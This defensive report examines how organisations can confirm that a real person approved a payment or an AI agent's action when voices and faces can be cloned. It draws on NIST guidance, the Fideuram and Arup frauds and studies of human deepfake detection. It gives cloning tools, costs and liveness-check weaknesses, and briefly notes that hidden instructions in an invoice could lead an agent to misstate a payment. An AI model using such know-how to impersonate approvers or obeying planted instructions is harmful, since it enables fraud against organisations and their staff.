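# Verifying that a real human approved an action when voices and faces can be synthesized

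## What an approval has to prove

Many organisations require a particular person's approval before they take a serious action. Banks ask for it before large payments, companies before changing a supplier's account details, and makers of AI agents (programs that do tasks for someone by operating other software) before steps the agent should not take alone. This approval has often come as a familiar voice on the telephone or a face on a screen. Software can now produce both from public material.

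Suppose an AI agent in a company's finance department has read an invoice, matched it to an order and prepared a $500,000 transfer to a supplier. The company's rules require a manager's consent. The agent is the requester, the person or program that asks for the action, and the manager is the approver, the person who must consent to it. The bank sees neither of them directly. It receives a message, a phone call or perhaps a video link, and it needs answers to four questions before it pays.

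1. Was it the right person? Say the manager's assistant knows the PIN of the manager's phone, reads the request carefully and approves it. A live human being has agreed to this very payment and understood it, but the company never gave the assistant that authority.
2. Was that person present now? A thief plays the bank a recording of the manager approving the same amount to the same supplier last month. The voice is genuine and so was the consent, for a payment that has already gone out.
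3. Did they approve this exact action? The manager reads and approves a payment of $50,000, and malicious software adds a zero before the instruction reaches the bank.
4. Did they understand it without being deceived? The manager, in person, approves the correct amount to the account number on the invoice. The invoice is a forgery and the account belongs to the thief.

An attacker can impersonate someone without synthetic media by replaying a genuine recording. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), an alert to the cryptocurrency industry, describes how the hackers take over a victim's chat account, invite the victim's contacts to a fake video meeting, and play webcam footage they secretly recorded of earlier victims. The targets see the real faces of people they know, none of whom is in the meeting. The hackers then feign a technical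 fault and talk the target into installing a "fix", which is malware. The FBI seized more than 900 such videos and puts the thefts at over $400 million in 18 months.

Existing rules for logging in cover part of what an approval has to prove. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for federal agencies, define replay resistance, which means that nobody should be able to log in by recording an old response and sending it again. A system can achieve this by attaching a fresh random number to every request and accepting only a response that incorporates it. The guidelines also define authentication intent, which means that the person must respond explicitly to each request. A face in front of a phone camera does not always establish intent, because the camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else.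 In such cases, NIST wants an explicit act, such as tapping a button.

Neither property concerns the amount or the account number. According to NIST's glossary, being able to produce a valid response on demand "proves that the claimant possesses and controls the authenticator". Here, an authenticator is a device or chip that holds a private key and uses it only after a local action such as a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. This proof applies to the login, so the manager can log in correctly and still approve the wrong payment.

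### What a person knows, has and is

Security engineers sort evidence of identity into three kinds, and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, uses the usual labels: something you know, something you have, and something you are. A password or PIN is something the manager knows. It works as long as nobody else learns it, and the manager can choose another after giving it away. A phone or security key is something the manager has. A thief must get hold of it, the owner may well notice the theft, and the bank can cancel it.

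The third kind is biometric, such as a face, a fingerprint, a voice or a way of walking. Speaker verification software relies on it when comparing a caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, and so does a bank clerk who recognises the manager's voice on the phone.

NIST notes that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets". Anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from an object or find a picture or recording online. A manager who has spoken at one conference has probably published enough of both to be imitated. The manager also cannot get a new voice the way a bank customer can get a new card. NIST mentions schemes for revoking a stored biometric template, but says that few are available. Even a widely available scheme would do little against a clone, which imitates the voice itself and would match the new template as well as the old one.

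The accuracy figures vendors quote can also mislead, because the false match rate measures how often a system confuses one person with another who isn't trying to impersonate them. NIST warns that this rate does not account for active impersonation. Its guidelines therefore allow a biometric only in combination with a physical authenticator, and they forbid voice comparison altogether.

### Copying a voice

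A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. The software is usually a text-to-speech model with one additional input, a sample of the person's voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recent model of this kind. It learned how text turns into sound from 6.1 million hours of speech by many speakers. The model represents sound as a sequence of compact codes, at fifteen frames per second, and predicts each new frame's codes from the text, the previous frames and the voice sample. A decoder then turns the codes into audio. The sample can be supplied as a recording (the clips in training lasted between one and sixty seconds) or as a speaker embedding, a list of 192 numbers that summarises how the voice sounds. Because the voice is an input, the model needs no further training to clone a new one.

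Zyphra, the company behind the model, has released it and its code for anyone to download. It generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, and the first sound arrives in under 0.8 seconds on the phone. That is fast enough for an impostor to hold a conversation by typing the replies or letting a language model write them.

A voice-similarity score gives a bank little basis for telling a cloned voice from the real speaker's. Clark and colleagues compared voices using software that scores similarity on a scale up to 100. Averaged over 55 sets of recordings in many languages, the clone scored 81.2 against the sample it imitated, while another genuine recording of the same speaker scored 73.8. This comparison somewhat favors the clone, because the clone imitates that one sample, whereas a real person sounds a little different on another occasion. The developers had also used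 the same scoring software to fine-tune the model, which scored 79.8 before that step. On recordings made in uncontrolled conditions, the genuine speaker scored slightly higher than the clone, 79.3 to 77.3.

Other systems train or adapt a model for each target, which takes more speech. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles how much speech six of these systems need per voice.

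| System | Type | Speech needed from the target | Training time or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | open source, text to speech | 0.5–2 minutes | about 10 minutes |
| Bert-VITS2 | open source, text to speech | 1–5 minutes | about 2 hours |
| RVC | open source, voice conversion | 10–30 minutes | about 2 hours |
| ElevenLabs | commercial, text to speech | 2–30 minutes | about $0.73 |
| Doubao | commercial, text to speech | 0.5–2 minutes | about $15 |
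| Aliyun | commercial, text to speech | 20–30 minutes | about $645 |

Unlike the other methods, voice conversion has the impostor speak while software changes the voice to someone else's. For systems that need no training per target, the computer scientist Siwei Lyu gives an even lower figure in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025), writing that a few seconds of audio are now enough for a convincing clone. The ethics statement of the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning model, lists impersonation and attempts to fool speaker verification among the possible uses.

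### Copying a face in live video

A deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. To make a live one, an impostor sits in front of an ordinary webcam. For each frame, the software finds the impostor's face, generates the target's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into the picture. It sends the result to a virtual camera, a driver that a meeting program reads as if it were a real webcam. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), the attacker needs one public photo, a consumer graphics card and minutes of setup.

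Their experiments used two open-source tools. DeepFaceLive applies a model trained beforehand for a particular face, and hobbyists share ready-made models of public figures. FaceFusion works directly from reference pictures. The researchers gave it four photos of each target and ran it on an RTX 5080 card. They also paired each impostor with targets of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either tends to spoil the swap, so a fraudster cannot yet use just anyone as the impostor.

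Until recently, speed limited at least some tools that start from a single picture. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that one such tool took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of full-resolution video, though it could have kept up at a lower resolution. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, run a much heavier video-generation model at 20 frames per second on one RTX 4090 card, and the swap stays stable for up to ten minutes. They save time by regenerating only the area around the face, since the rest of the picture already exists, and by limiting how much of its earlier output the model uses.

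Services that examine faces remotely try to catch such fakes with a liveness check, which tests whether the sample comes from a living person in front of the sensor. The user typically has to turn their head, smile or cover an eye. A fraudster can try to defeat the check in two ways. In a presentation attack, he presents a fake, such as a printed photograph or a recording played through a loudspeaker, to a genuine camera or microphone. In an injection attack, he feeds fake data into the software in place of the sensor's signal, for example with a virtual camera. The difference matters to buyers of these services because the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks does not cover injection through a virtual camera, as Firc and colleagues point out.

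A random instruction, such as to turn the head, defeats a video that the fraudster prepared in advance. It is much less effective against a live face swap if the software checks only for the right movement, because the impostor turns his own head and the swapped face moves with it.

### Where the comparison happens

When a bank asks the manager for a selfie or a spoken phrase, the sample travels over the internet and a server compares it with the one on file. The server receives only data and has to infer from it whether a real sensor has just recorded a real person. Anyone with a good enough copy can submit it from anywhere, and a method that works on one customer may work on thousands. NIST recommends comparing samples on the user's own device because the potential for large-scale attacks is greater with central systems. If an organisation does compare samples centrally, the guidelines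 require it to authenticate the sensor, or the device that contains it, before capturing a sample.

Unlocking a banking app with the same face works differently. The phone itself makes the comparison, and a match releases a private key that the phone uses to answer the bank's request. The face data never leaves the device. Passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords, can work this way. A perfect video of the manager is useless to somebody without access to the key. A thief who has the phone must still fool its sensor, and NIST's rules allow five failed attempts in a row, or ten if the sensor can detect fakes, before the system starts to impose delays.

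This arrangement can still fail. The bank doesn't see the person's face, so it learns only that somebody unlocked a key it had earlier linked to the manager. The assistant who has the PIN can therefore approve a payment, and so can a thief who has persuaded the help desk to register his own phone in the manager's name. Some passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account, and whoever takes over that account may obtain the key too. Malware can also show one payment on the screen and send the key a different one to sign. Of these attacks, the call to the help desk is the one that voice cloning most clearly makes easier.

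### When the requester is an agent

An AI agent can ask for consent far more often than a colleague would. If it prepares 200 payments in an eight-hour day, the manager gets a request about every two and a half minutes and, at thirty seconds each, spends an hour and forty minutes a day approving them. Attackers already use repeated requests against login systems. In what NIST calls authentication fatigue attacks, they trigger one request after another until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST used to accept a method in which the user compared two codes and tapped to approve, but withdrew it because people tapped without comparing. It now requires the user to transfer the code from one device to the other, and recommends limiting how many notifications a system may send. Even if an agent is honest and isn't trying to wear the manager down, the manager probably won't read its two-hundredth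 request of the day any more carefully.

Fraudsters can automate their work too. Lyu writes that a language model can draft the script for a deepfake and AI agents can run the whole process. He also writes that some large retailers report more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day.

The agent that prepared the $500,000 transfer can also write the summary that the manager reads before approving it. If the agent misread the invoice, or if someone hid instructions to it in the invoice, the manager gets a summary that repeats the error and fluently explains why the payment is in order.

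## Fideuram, 2026: a cloned voice confirms a €95 million request

A forged request can also deceive an approver who deals only with people. In February 2026 fraudsters persuaded the chairman of Fideuram, an Italian private bank that manages about €450 billion, to have about €95 million sent abroad. Fideuram belongs to Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. The newspaper Corriere della Sera broke the story seven months later, and most Italian accounts follow its reconstruction. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Both banks declined to comment. The strongest public evidence is a Milan judge's seizure order, which Italian newspapers have described.

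### The message, the call and the emails

The chairman, Paolo Molesini, first received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive. The impostor asked for several urgent transfers so that Intesa would not miss a financial deal abroad. According to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), the impostor alluded to technical problems that kept Intesa from acting directly, which explained why the money had to come from Fideuram. The total was close to €100 million, a normal size for such a deal and well within Fideuram's means.

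Molesini then got a call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, head of the Italian arm of the international law firm A&O Shearman. The caller claimed to be the intermediary in the deal. Molesini knew Nastasi personally and recognised the voice. Il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026) reports that the real Nastasi knew nothing about any of this.

Reuters' sources say that the fraudsters used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, and the Italian papers agree. None of these reports mentions a recording or technical analysis of the call, so a skilled human mimic remains possible, but a clone is more likely because recordings of a prominent lawyer are easy to find online. An Il Fatto Quotidiano headline attributes the call to Intesa's chief executive (Zazoom's *Una telefonata dall’ad di Intesa* (2026) reposts the article), but the more detailed accounts all say that the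 caller imitated the lawyer.

Emails that seemed to come from the law firm then gave the names and account details of the companies to pay. Molesini told Fideuram's finance director to make the transfers, and he or she did so. Most of the money went to China and Hong Kong. The fraudsters did not need to break into any computer system.

It is unclear how long the fraud took. Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026) reports that the money left within a few hours, while La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* dates the fraud to 23–25 February. If the transfers were spread over three days, questioning the first could have given the bank a chance to stop the later ones.

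### The alarm and the recoveries

Fideuram's internal controls eventually raised the alarm, though the reports do not explain what triggered it. The bank alerted other banks and authorities in several countries. A bank in China blocked more than €40 million and sent it back. Fideuram also filed a criminal complaint. Milan prosecutors, working with magistrates in Lisbon through the EU agency Eurojust, found another €13 million at a bank in Portugal. In May the Milan judge Sonia Mancini signed the order freezing that money, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026).

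The five-page order names one suspect, a 48-year-old Israeli man, together with persons unknown. The suspected offences are aggravated fraud and impersonation, according to an article from the news site Open that Zazoom reposted as *Indagato un israeliano per la truffa all'ex presidente di banca Fideuram* (2026). Investigators have linked nearly €4 million to him. That money passed through accounts in Malta, then Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then a Canadian money-transfer platform, and ended up in two bitcoin wallets. Corriere della Sera, whose text appears in Zazoom's *Truffa Fideuram indagato un 48enne israeliano* (2026), asks whether the man exists under that identity. If he doesn't, a bank or payment platform along the route probably accepted a false identity too.

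Molesini resigned on 12 March, citing personal reasons, and Fideuram gave no further explanation at the time. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation, according to Reuters' sources.

The reported sums do not add up. Reuters' sources say that €95 million left, about €53 million came back and some €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Il Giornale reports that €59 million was recovered, which would account for the difference, but the two recoveries it lists total only a little over €53 million. Open and La Stampa put the loss at €39.5 million, which would fit if the "more than" €40 million from China and "more than" €13 million in Portugal totalled €55.5 million.

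Fideuram's half-year report to 30 June shows a similar amount, with €38 million of charges unrelated to ordinary business, compared with none a year earlier. The newspaper La Verità, reposted in Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), attributes the charge to the fraud. It seems safe to put the loss between €36 million and €40 million.

### Checking the approver and checking the requester

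Molesini was the approver, since the finance department acted on his word. He was the right person, or at least the finance director accepted his authority. He was present and, as far as anyone has reported, the payments that left the bank were the ones he had ordered. Only the last of the four questions gets a clear no, because Molesini did not understand what he was approving. He believed that Intesa's chief executive had asked for it.

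A stricter check on Molesini's identity would therefore not have helped. He would have passed facial recognition and a liveness check, and he could have unlocked a passkey himself. Even if he had used his own key to sign each amount and account number, the signatures would only have correctly recorded that he approved payments to the thieves' accounts.

Nobody had properly checked the requester. Verifying the approver tells a bank whether its chairman really said yes, but not whether the person who asked him was who they claimed to be. At Fideuram, Molesini had to check that alone, with only a phone and his own hearing.

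He may well have felt that he had checked the request, because a message from the chief executive, a call from a lawyer he knew and emails from the lawyer's firm all agreed. They agreed because the same people had made them, using channels they had supplied themselves. A confirmation adds evidence only if it arrives through a separate channel, one that the requester neither supplied nor controls.

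The request came as text, which anyone can write under another person's name. The cloned voice was used to confirm it, by impersonating a lawyer outside the bank whom Molesini trusted and who seemed to know about the deal independently. A voice on the phone used to be reasonable confirmation, because few criminals could imitate a particular lawyer to someone who knew him.

The finance director, by contrast, was dealing with a genuine requester, the chairman. If he had gone to Molesini's office and asked whether to send the money, Molesini would have said yes. An AI agent doing the finance director's job would have paid if it had checked only that the order came from the chairman. The check has to go back to the person in whose name the request was first made, in this case Messina.

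### What would have stopped the transfers

Suppose Fideuram had accepted group payment requests only with a digital signature from the chief executive's key, covering the amount and the receiving account. The fraudsters could copy a name and a voice, but they could not have produced that signature without the key. The lawyer's call would also have been irrelevant, because a third party's confirmation could not have replaced the signature.

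The weak point of a signature rule would have been any exception to it. The fraudster posing as Messina had already claimed technical problems at Intesa, and could have added that the signing system was down. The rule protects the bank only if the finance department may refuse an unsigned request from the top of the group, even when the deal is urgent and the chairman is asking what is taking so long. A signature also doesn't help if someone has deceived the chief executive himself.

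A call-back would have taken much less effort. If Molesini had rung Messina on a number from Intesa's directory, Messina would have told him that he had sent no message. A call to Nastasi through the law firm's switchboard would also have exposed the fraud. Replying to the WhatsApp message, or ringing a number given in one of the emails, might only have reached the fraudsters. The call also has to be compulsory, because a chairman who has just recognised a friend's voice sees little reason to make it and may hesitate to bother the group's chief executive, who has apparently just told him to hurry.

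A second approver would have helped only if that person had checked the request independently. Molesini and the finance director both handled these payments, but the finance director carried out what Molesini had decided. A third executive shown the same emails and the chairman's explanation would probably have approved the payments in good faith too. An independent approver has to contact the supposed requester without relying on what the first approver says, and needs enough authority to refuse a chairman.

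Fideuram's controls detected the irregularities after the money had gone. It is hard to say, without knowing what triggered them, whether the orders alone would have been enough. If so, running the same controls before releasing the money, with a delay for large payments to new foreign accounts, might have saved the entire sum. This would slow payments, and a genuine deal might sometimes fall through.

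### The Moratti fraud

A year earlier, in early 2025, fraudsters posing as the staff of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, rang some of the country's richest people. Victims then heard what seemed to be Crosetto's own voice, asking for money to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, the impersonator said that he could not use the ministry's funds and that the Bank of Italy would pay the victims back. The calls appeared to come from the telephone numbers of Crosetto's real staff.

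The targets included Giorgio Armani, Pirelli's chairman Marco Tronchetti Provera and the Prada co-founder Patrizio Bertelli. Many of the calls aroused suspicion immediately. ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025) reports that Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million and that the fraudsters asked him for a second million. Investigators found the money in Dutch bank accounts, and Moratti got almost all of it back.

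Moratti, like Molesini, was entitled to approve the payment, and the requester was again an impostor. In Moratti's case, however, the fraudsters cloned the voice of the supposed requester himself, and he was spending his own money, with no finance department or internal controls. The many failed calls suggest that a familiar voice is often not enough to convince people when the story is strange. The fraudsters who targeted Fideuram told a more ordinary story, about an urgent deal within a banking group, and used a cloned voice to confirm it.

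### How much money is involved

Milan prosecutors are investigating two more bank frauds that used cloned voices, according to il Giornale. In one, a bank manager authorised about €24 million of payments in May 2026, and the money moved between Spain, Singapore, Hong Kong and Bahrain before investigators recovered part of it in Barcelona. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million, some of which was found in Croatia. La Stampa names the two victims as Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank. Including Fideuram, the three banks sent about €121 million. Prosecutors have not so far connected the cases.

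Voice cloning does not account for all of that. Criminals have long posed as executives to get employees to send money, a crime known as CEO fraud. Il Giornale reports that the gaming company Sisal lost €5.5 million and the engineering group Maire Tecnimont €18 million to earlier deceptions, and it describes the cloned voice as the new element at Fideuram. Nobody knows how many of the recent victims would have paid after receiving only the messages and emails.

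Wider totals can also be incomplete. The FBI's annual internet crime figures, for example, rely on complaints filed by victims, and some victims never file one. A company that does go to the police may still not disclose the fraud publicly. Fideuram's half-year accounts listed its loss under a general heading, next to a remark about growing operational risks from fraud, and a newspaper later explained what had happened.

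Counts of AI-related fraud are less certain still, because they depend on victims knowing that AI was involved. Molesini recognised his lawyer's voice and learned only later that it was fake. Someone who never finds out will report an ordinary payment fraud, and someone fooled by a human impostor may blame AI. The amounts also depend on when the victim reports them. Fideuram could truthfully have reported a loss of €95 million on the day it discovered the fraud, and less than half that a few months later.

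## Arup, 2024: a video meeting with false colleagues

The caller who deceived Fideuram's chairman imitated one person, but in January 2024 fraudsters faked a whole video meeting to deceive an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering firm. The employee sent them HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The police did not name the company when they announced the case that February, but later reports identify it as Arup (e.g. China Daily, 2024).

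In mid-January the employee, who worked in the finance department, received a message about a secret transaction in the name of the company's UK-based chief financial officer. Kong, in *‘Everyone looked real’*, calls it "what appeared to be a phishing message", and the employee reportedly suspected phishing. The sender then invited him to a video meeting, where he saw people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police told the public broadcaster RTHK (2024) that he was the only real person in the meeting.

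He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. According to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, he made them in less than a week, and the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make their story more believable to the Hong Kong staff. He discovered the fraud when he spoke to head office.

### A recording or a live fake

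Acting Senior Superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police said that the fraudsters had made the videos of the false colleagues in advance and that the victim had no dialogue with the people in them, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). This method is simpler than live face swapping. In June the city's security secretary gave legislators the same account in a written reply, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*. The fraudster gave orders, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

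The fraudsters used video and audio of the real executives that anyone could find online. According to a notice from the Macao Government, fraudsters can make such a fake by downloading a genuine video, altering the lip movements, adding a synthetic voice and playing the result into the call.

The two official statements, made more than four months apart, are the best evidence available, although the investigation was still open when the second was made. The one-to-one calls are harder to explain, since a recording cannot answer questions, but a second Hong Kong fraud suggests that a recording may deceive an employee anyway. In May 2024 an employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a false finance chief and then sent almost HK$4 million. Police believe that the fraudster played altered public footage in that case too.

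An unexpected question might have exposed the recording at Arup. But a finance clerk in a meeting with the group's finance chief expects mostly to listen, and this clerk was apparently in a hurry. The police have since advised people in video meetings to ask questions and to have the other person turn their head. Both checks should work against a recording, but much less well against a live face swap.

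The Arup case is therefore poor evidence that criminals could hold a live video conversation using another person's face in 2024. The technology exists, but Firc and colleagues tested it in a laboratory with only six participants. The call to Fideuram's chairman was presumably live, but it faked only a voice. The North Korean hackers in the FBI's alert also needed only recordings and an excuse, since criminals who can end a meeting whenever they like have little need for a live fake.

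### Is this voice or face synthetic?

The employee believed what he saw and heard, and experiments suggest that most people could have been fooled too. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can tell that a voice or face is synthetic. A few have tested whether people mistake a copy for the person it imitates, which is closer to what happens on a call.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test so far, run as an online game. Players heard one English clip at a time, replayed it as often as they liked and chose "real" or "fake". Half of the clips were genuine, so guessing would score 50%. The 1,768 players gave 35,532 answers and were right 68.7% of the time. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the genuine recordings.

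The fakes came from 138 systems, and some were much harder to catch than others. Players caught only 61.3% of the clips from commercial services and 65.9% of those from models that, like ZONOS3-Mini, generate speech as a sequence of sound codes. These are the tools a fraudster is most likely to use. But by design, the game played clips from the hardest systems more often, which lowers the average.

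In an earlier version of the game, in 2021, 472 players caught 72.9% of fakes and accepted 72.7% of genuine clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech without getting worse at hearing fakes. But people who call more of everything fake should catch more fakes, and the later players did not. A measure called d′ (d-prime) separates suspicion from the ability to tell real from fake by comparing the share of fakes caught with the share of genuine items wrongly called fake. It is zero for someone who can't tell them apart, however suspicious that person is. The pooled figures imply that d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so players got worse at telling real from fake. The comparison is rough, because the players were volunteers and the two games used different recordings. Growing suspicion isn't universal either, since listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic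 but not (yet) hyperrealistic* leaned towards calling voice clones human.

At these error rates, a finance department could not rely on listening for fakes to protect payments. Suppose it receives 1,000 calls and one is fake. Staff who performed like Müller and Choong's players would reject about 359 genuine callers and still have more than a one-in-four chance of accepting the fake. In practice, staff would expect few fakes, so they would reject fewer genuine callers but miss more fakes.

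Other studies give similar or worse results. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to clone 220 speakers from only two short recordings each. Their 300 listeners correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would again give 50%.

*As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5% in detecting deepfakes. People did best on audio, at 62.1%, followed by video at 57.3% and still images at 53.2%. This ranking is uncertain because the audio estimate rests on only eight results and could plausibly lie between 38% and 83%. For still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an accuracy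 of 56.1% from 36 studies with 13,197 participants.

### Is this the person I know?

An employee on a call is more likely to wonder whether a voice belongs to his boss than whether it is synthetic. Barrington and colleagues tested how well people judge a speaker's identity separately, with 304 other listeners who heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were artificial.

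| What the listener heard | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11.1% |

The bottom row shows that the listeners were good at telling people apart, even people who sounded alike, so they were not simply answering "same" every time. The clones passed because they reproduced the features listeners use to recognise a person. Being good at recognising voices therefore offers little protection, and may make someone more confident in a false identification.

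The listeners had never met the speakers, but research on famous faces gives little reason to think a friend or colleague would do better. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, used ChatGPT to make pictures of 100 celebrities and mixed them with real photographs. Their 115 participants were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers estimated that participants accepted 59% of the real photographs when they barely knew the face and 79% when they knew it very well. The estimated share of fakes they caught did not rise with familiarity, and if anything fell from 34% to 29%. Knowing a face well helps people confirm a likeness, and these fakes were good likenesses. The study used still pictures of celebrities, though, and movement might give away a fake colleague on video.

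The evidence on familiar voices is thinner. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (Barnekow et al., 2021) tested a clone of a professor's voice on students, colleagues and strangers. On average, listeners spotted the fake only 37% of the time. One group of students who knew the voice very well did better, perhaps partly because they were more motivated and had younger ears.

In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than real recordings, or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy. Friends may notice something slightly wrong with a clone. But the participants were only giving their impressions, and a listener can easily blame slight unease on a bad connection. Fideuram's chairman, who knew the lawyer personally,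 still believed the voice was his.

### Whether training, comparison or warnings help

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Gray, Davis and colleagues tried to train people to spot synthetic faces. For about five minutes, they pointed out typical faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave feedback on practice pictures. Some participants were super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The synthetic faces did not depict real people, so the study tested only whether participants could spot fakes. In a further experiment, Kramer and colleagues tried a different aid, placing two genuine photographs of a celebrity beside a doubtful one of the same person.

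| Who judged, and with what help | What the figure counts | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers, brief training (Gray and colleagues) | synthetic faces caught | 31% | 51% |
| Super-recognisers, brief training (Gray and colleagues) | synthetic faces caught | 41% | 64% |
| Ordinary viewers, two genuine photographs (Kramer and colleagues) | synthetic faces caught | 32% | 56% |
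| Players, feedback after each clip (Müller and Choong) | all answers correct | 67% in the first five rounds | 71% after 15 rounds |
| Many studies, various aids (*As good as chance*) | all answers correct | 55.5% | 65.1% |
| Many studies of faces, various aids (Stockner and colleagues) | all answers correct | 56.1% | 62.2% |

Training only brought the ordinary viewers in the first row up to the level of guessing, raising their d′ from about −0.5 to roughly zero. Before training they did worse than guessing because the synthetic faces seemed more real to them than the real ones. Only the trained super-recognisers could reliably tell the two kinds of face apart. The training also depends on visible faults that better software may not produce. In the listening game, most players dropped out early, so part of the apparent learning may be due to better players continuing.

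Training people to detect fake voices has helped less. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, played 30 listeners about 12 minutes of speech labelled "human" or "AI". Afterwards the listeners' brain responses differed between the two kinds of speech, but their answers showed no significant improvement. They had mainly become more likely to answer "AI". Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, found that playing people examples of fakes raised their score from 73.8% to 75.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Averaging many listeners' answers to each clip raised it to about 95%, probably because different people make different mistakes, but someone on a call with his boss can't poll other listeners.

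General warnings do not look promising either. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic. Changing the instructions, the listeners' mood or the labels describing each recording's source had no overall effect on accuracy, and the listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. A warning may also make staff distrust genuine callers, which is a risk for any company that sometimes needs them to act quickly on a real instruction.

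### From the laboratory to a call

Laboratory listeners know that some of the voices are fake, can concentrate on the sound, and risk nothing by answering "fake". An employee on a call is thinking about the payment, hears everything once over a compressed line, and may offend a superior by expressing doubt. Barrington and colleagues expect people to be easier to fool outside the laboratory because they are less attentive. Barnekow and colleagues add that people are under time pressure and that most do not consider the possibility of a fake.

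Experiments have reproduced only parts of this situation. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) had 30 people judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned while doing a simple memory task. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and in a second experiment they did better when related news footage was playing. Mild distraction may matter less than expected, but a memory task is a weak substitute for pressure from an impatient finance chief.

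Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used scripts closer to the content of a fraud. They wrote four openings for scam calls, each lasting 10 to 15 seconds, and had people and speech software deliver the same words. Their 22 participants labelled only 37.5% of the clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and were often fairly confident when wrong. Many took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker, although both versions had the same scripted "uhs" and "ums". With so few participants and only four voices, two human and two artificial, the result may reflect how those particular voices sounded. The artificial ones were stock voices and did not imitate anyone the participants knew.

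A real call gives the listener an advantage over these tests because it can go on for longer. In a small follow-up by Barrington and colleagues, 30 listeners had a median accuracy of 56.7% on scripted clips, 76.7% on spontaneous ones, and 83.3% when the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The researchers suggest drawing a suspicious caller into a longer conversation with open-ended questions, though they want a larger study to confirm the effect. Because the recording could not have replied, Arup's employee would have learned more from trying this than from listening for subtle cues in the voice.

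### Doubting the story

People are often better at noticing an odd request than a false voice. Most of the warning signs at Arup were in the first message, in which a supposed senior executive abroad contacted a branch employee about a secret transaction. The employee needed no technical knowledge to find this suspicious, and neither did many of the people called by the fake Italian defence minister.

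The request was still odd after the meeting. The transaction was still secret, and the employee had still not contacted the finance chief independently. He had only seen some familiar faces, which were weak evidence that the request was real. Participants in *Is this real?* accepted 75% of genuine videos and 50% of deepfakes as real. Suppose the employee had put the chance of fraud at 80% before the meeting, and the real finance chief would have held such a meeting too. At those rates, a video that looked genuine should have lowered his estimate only to about 73%. More faces in the same meeting should hardly have lowered it further, since whoever faked the first could have faked the others.

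Judging a request by its story also has limits. Fraudsters can choose a more ordinary story, as they did at Fideuram, and real companies do sometimes have confidential, urgent deals. Tu and others, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, found that people targeted by telephone scams often comply even after voicing suspicion. An employee with doubts therefore needs something definite to do about them, and permission to hold the payment in the meantime. At Arup, a conversation with head office exposed the fraud, but only after the fifteenth transfer.

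## Ferrari, 2024: a personal question, call-backs and live challenges

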